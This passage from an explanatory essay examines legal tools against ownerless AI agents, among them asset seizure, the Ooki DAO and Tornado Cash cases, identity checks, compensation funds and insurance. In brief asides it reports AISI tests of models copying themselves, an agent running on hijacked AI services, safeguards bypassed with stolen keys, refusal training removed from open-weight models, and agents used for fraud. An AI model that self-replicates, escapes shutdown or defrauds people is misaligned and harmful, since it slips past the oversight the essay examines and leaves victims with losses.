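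AISI considered these models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence undetected. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four 13% of the time. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that AISI had no evidence yet of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. But the results are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

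### Acting against property

A court that cannot find an owner may still be able to seize the owner's property. Leibo and colleagues take ships as their model. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. The authorities arrest it in port, and if no owner comes to defend the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. An owner who wants the ship back has to appear or provide security, so an arrest can draw out an owner the claimant could not find.

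Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's operating money or "arrest" its software. The money is the better target because an agent's operator, unlike the owner of an arrested ship, can start an identical copy within minutes and so has no reason to come to court to recover the original.

In the United States, *civil forfeiture* lets the government sue property that it connects to a crime, so cases have names such as *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*. The government usually has to show that the connection is more likely than not, but it does not have to convict or identify the owner. It publishes a notice and can take the property if nobody makes a valid claim. The procedure suits a cryptocurrency wallet with no known owner, but it can be unfair to innocent owners, who may have to pay a lawyer more than the property is worth to get it back.

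Courts can authorise a seizure before anyone is arrested. In May 2021, the company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers 75 bitcoins after an attack led it to shut down a major American fuel pipeline. A month later, the FBI seized 63.7 of those bitcoins under a court warrant, using the private key to the wallet that held them. The warrant would not have been enough without the key, because no bank held the money.

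Cryptocurrency is easier to freeze if it is held by an exchange, a business that holds it for customers. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), the English High Court froze 96 bitcoins that investigators had traced to an exchange, although the hackers who had extorted them were still anonymous. Claimants can ask a judge to freeze an account without first telling its holder, which matters because an agent that learned of the request could empty the account in seconds.

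Courts can order a hosting company to shut an agent down. The order should require the company to copy the server's contents first, because deleting the server could destroy the prompts, payment records and wallet keys that investigators need.

### Suing an organisation with no officers

A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) has no directors. People who hold its digital tokens vote on how to run shared software, often without revealing their names. In 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO over an unregistered trading platform. The company bZeroX had built the platform and handed control to the DAO in 2021. The CFTC alleged that bZeroX's founders did this to escape regulation.

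The CFTC could not find an address for the DAO or anyone authorised to accept legal papers, so it delivered them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on its discussion forum. Someone soon acknowledged the lawsuit in a forum post and discussed what to do next.

Judge William Orrick rejected the argument, made by cryptocurrency groups and investment firms, that the DAO was a technology and so could not be sued. In his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), he pointed to the platform's administrator keys, which could change its code, suspend trading and direct its funds. The token holders decided how to use those keys, and the CFTC was suing the organisation for their choices. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) explains that he treated the DAO as equivalent to an unincorporated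 association, a group that can be sued without being a company. When the CFTC told him that the two founders held tokens, he ordered the agency to serve them as well.

Nobody defended the case, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading bans. It also ordered any web host or domain company in the United States that learned of the order to take down the DAO's trading pages and preserve its records. These companies could comply without the DAO's cooperation. The penalty was harder to enforce because the CFTC still had to find someone with money. According to the CFTC (2023), it had already established in a separate order that the founders were liable for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

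The case would help more against an agent controlled by a group of anonymous people than against one that nobody controls. A court requires notice so that someone has a chance to respond, but if the agent itself runs the help chat box, a human may never read papers served through it.

### Code that nobody can own

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned it, accusing it of laundering money for North Korean hackers and others. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that this prohibited Americans from any dealings with it. Six users sued over the sanctions.

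The Treasury relied on a law that lets it block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The trial court deferred to the Treasury's definition of property and accepted that Tornado Cash's smart contracts met it. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the court reasoned that the DAO behind the mixer had an interest in the contracts because they brought it revenue.

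In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court reversed that decision for the contracts that nobody could change. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that the court ruled this way because nobody could own these contracts or exclude others from using them, and even their creators could not alter or remove them. 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) adds that the contracts fell outside the Treasury's definition of property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

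*Ooki* and *Van Loon* are consistent, because the token holders in *Ooki* had keys that controlled the software, while nobody could control the Tornado Cash contracts in *Van Loon*. Most agents are more like the software in *Ooki*, because they run on computers whose owners can switch them off. A widely downloaded set of weights is more like the Tornado Cash contracts, because nobody can stop everyone else from using it. An order blocking "the model" might therefore fail where an order against one server or wallet would succeed.

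In *Van Loon*, the court interpreted a single sanctions law, and Congress could widen that law's definition of property. A wider definition would have let the Treasury punish people for using the contracts, but it would not have removed them from the blockchain. Prosecutors also pursued the software's developers. Unlock Blockchain reports that one Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, was sentenced to 64 months in prison, and that US prosecutors charged two others. Prosecutors cannot do this if nobody knows who built an agent.

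### Finding a new owner

The law could also give an ownerless agent to someone new. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions after the record of its ownership is lost. Nobody pays tax on the income, so the newsletter can undercut competitors whose owners do. Fagan worries that people would deliberately create untraceable agents to gain this advantage.

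He proposes using property law to give the agent an owner. If the agent runs on a server that only one person or company uses, that person or company would generally own it, much as a landowner can own a beehive on their land. If it runs on a shared cloud service, the first person to gain access to its decrypted code and take control would own it, as a hunter owns a wild animal he catches. Where catching an agent costs more than the agent is worth, a government or charity could pay a bounty.

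This would work best for a profitable and harmless agent like the newsletter. It would be harder to apply to an agent that has defrauded people. If the new owner takes on its debts, nobody will claim it. If the debts disappear, the original operator could have a friend "find" the agent and keep the money. Maritime law avoids this because some claims stay attached to a ship when it changes hands. A similar rule could require the finder to pay victims from the agent's money before keeping the rest.

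Bounties could also encourage the problem they are meant to solve. If launching an agent costs $50 and capturing one earns $1,000, people will launch agents to capture them. Hunters might break into the accounts of honest companies whose agents only looked ownerless. Capturing one copy of an agent also leaves any other copies running.

### Identity checks by gatekeepers

All of these measures come after the harm. Gatekeepers could act earlier by refusing to rent computers or open accounts for people who will not identify themselves.

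US banks and most cryptocurrency exchanges already have to do this, and from July 2027 the EU will ban cryptocurrency businesses from offering anonymous accounts. *The Agent Economy* (2026) explains that an agent without a legal sponsor cannot use traditional financial services, and proposes blockchains as an alternative.

Rules for identifying customers are weaker in computing. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule was still a proposal in 2025, and there is no clear sign that the department has finalised it since. It would not cover American customers. US law also has no general requirement that web hosts identify the people who rent their servers.

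A wider duty to check identity would burden many honest customers. Suppose a cloud company has a million small customers, 200 of whom run harmful agents. If an identity check catches 60% of the harmful customers and wrongly rejects 1% of the honest ones, it stops 120 harmful customers and turns away about 10,000 honest ones. Hadfield and colleagues think extending identity checks across the economy would be onerous and hard to do effectively or uniformly.

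Operators could also rent from companies in countries with no such rules. Some hosts make a business of ignoring complaints. Governments can pressure these companies directly, as the United States, Britain and Australia did in February 2025 when they sanctioned the Russian host Zservers. But a small open-weight model can run on a home computer, where there is no host to pressure.

Hadfield and colleagues favour limits on the transactions agents can make and procedures for freezing rogue agents' accounts, but warn that overly strict rules could push agents towards less regulated systems such as cryptocurrency. They consider cryptocurrency especially risky because it has no built-in identity checks and nobody can reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has authorised it. This would restrain agents on closed models, but someone with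 an open-weight model could train the refusal out.

Some cryptocurrency can be frozen, however. *Stablecoins*, which aim to hold a fixed value such as one dollar, are usually issued by a company that can freeze individual coins, whereas Bitcoin has no issuer that could be ordered to do this. A US law of July 2025 requires the stablecoin issuers it covers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order.

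Stolen accounts are the hardest problem for identity checks, because the customer who passed the check is real and innocent. The agent Symantec caught ran on hijacked AI services, so a check at sign-up would have identified the victims of the hijacking. Cloud companies would do better to watch for sudden changes in how customers use their accounts. The checks may also become easier to pass, since getting through a bank's identity check is one of the skills AISI tests.

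### Why stopping an agent deters so little

Suppose an agent running on an open-weight model sells dishwashers that do not exist. It takes $500 from each of 200 buyers, or $100,000 in all. The operator withdraws $60,000 before a court freezes the remaining $40,000 at an exchange. The agent has stopped, but nobody knows who the operator is. If the court divides the frozen money equally, each buyer gets back $200 and has lost $300.

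The fraud cost him $5,000 to run, so his profit is $55,000. He would have lost money only if the court had seized more than 95% of the proceeds. A legislature can raise a fine to make up for a low chance of imposing it, but a court that can seize only the proceeds can never take more than the fraud brought in. Seizure makes fraud less profitable and may deter some operators, but it cannot replace the threat of a penalty.

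| Measure | Who carries it out | What it achieves | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a server | Hosting company | Stops one copy and can preserve evidence | Running another copy elsewhere |
| Freezing an account | Bank, exchange or stablecoin issuer | Keeps money available for victims | Moving it to a wallet that only he controls |
| Forfeiture | Government, through a court | Takes the proceeds, which may go to victims | Spending the money first |
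| Taking down a website | Host or domain company | Protects future victims | Opening a site under another name |
| Identity checks | Cloud and payment companies | Makes it harder to start again | Using stolen accounts or his own computer |

These measures sometimes help identify a responsible person. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unknown people who had used stolen login keys to get around the safeguards on its AI services. A court let it seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft said group members then began blaming one another, and in February 2025 it named four defendants.

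### Paying victims without finding the wrongdoer

A compensation fund could cover the $300 that each buyer is still missing. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau has for decades paid people injured by untraceable drivers. Motor insurers finance it, so other drivers ultimately bear the cost. A levy on AI developers, cloud companies or businesses that deploy agents could finance a similar fund for victims of untraceable agents. The levy would be hard to collect from developers who give their models away or are based abroad, and it would charge careful companies for harm they did not cause.

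Fraudulent claims would be another problem. EU law lets countries exclude property damage by unidentified vehicles from their road accident funds, unless the accident also caused significant injuries, because a driver who dents his own car could blame a stranger who drove away. Similarly, someone who lost money in an ordinary bad deal could blame an unknown AI agent. A fund could require evidence that an agent was involved, but victims of well-hidden agents would struggle to provide it.

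One way around this is to compensate a type of loss whether or not AI caused it. Since October 2024, British payment companies have generally had to reimburse consumers, up to £85,000, when fraudsters trick them into making certain bank transfers. The sender's payment company and the recipient's split the cost. Under a rule like this, the buyers of the imaginary dishwashers could recover their money without proving that an agent wrote the listing. The rule also gives payment companies a financial reason to check who opens accounts with them. It does not cover payments in cryptocurrency, and it would not compensate Shambaugh or a company whose network an agent has damaged.

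Compulsory insurance cannot fill the remaining gap by itself, because criminals who hide their identity will not buy it. It is more promising for agents that start with a responsible owner and later lose him. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have insurance or registered capital, and compare this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could trade with and that capped the owner's liability. The money would still be available to victims after the owner died.

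Insurance would protect strangers better if insurers could not refuse to pay them because of something the owner did. Rajagopalan's proposal, as described in the abstract on Marginal Revolution, draws partly on the rules for motor carriers. Under US trucking rules, an insurer may have to pay an injured member of the public for an accident that the policy does not cover, and then recover the money from the trucking company. If an agent had no owner, the insurer would have nobody to recover the money from and would have to charge for that risk in advance.

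Insurance could also limit how long an agent keeps running without an owner, if hosts accepted only insured agents. If an owner died halfway through a one-year policy, victims could claim against the insurer for six more months. The host would then suspend the agent unless someone renewed the policy. An agent with its own money might itself try to renew the policy, and the insurer would have to decide whether to cover an agent with nobody in charge.
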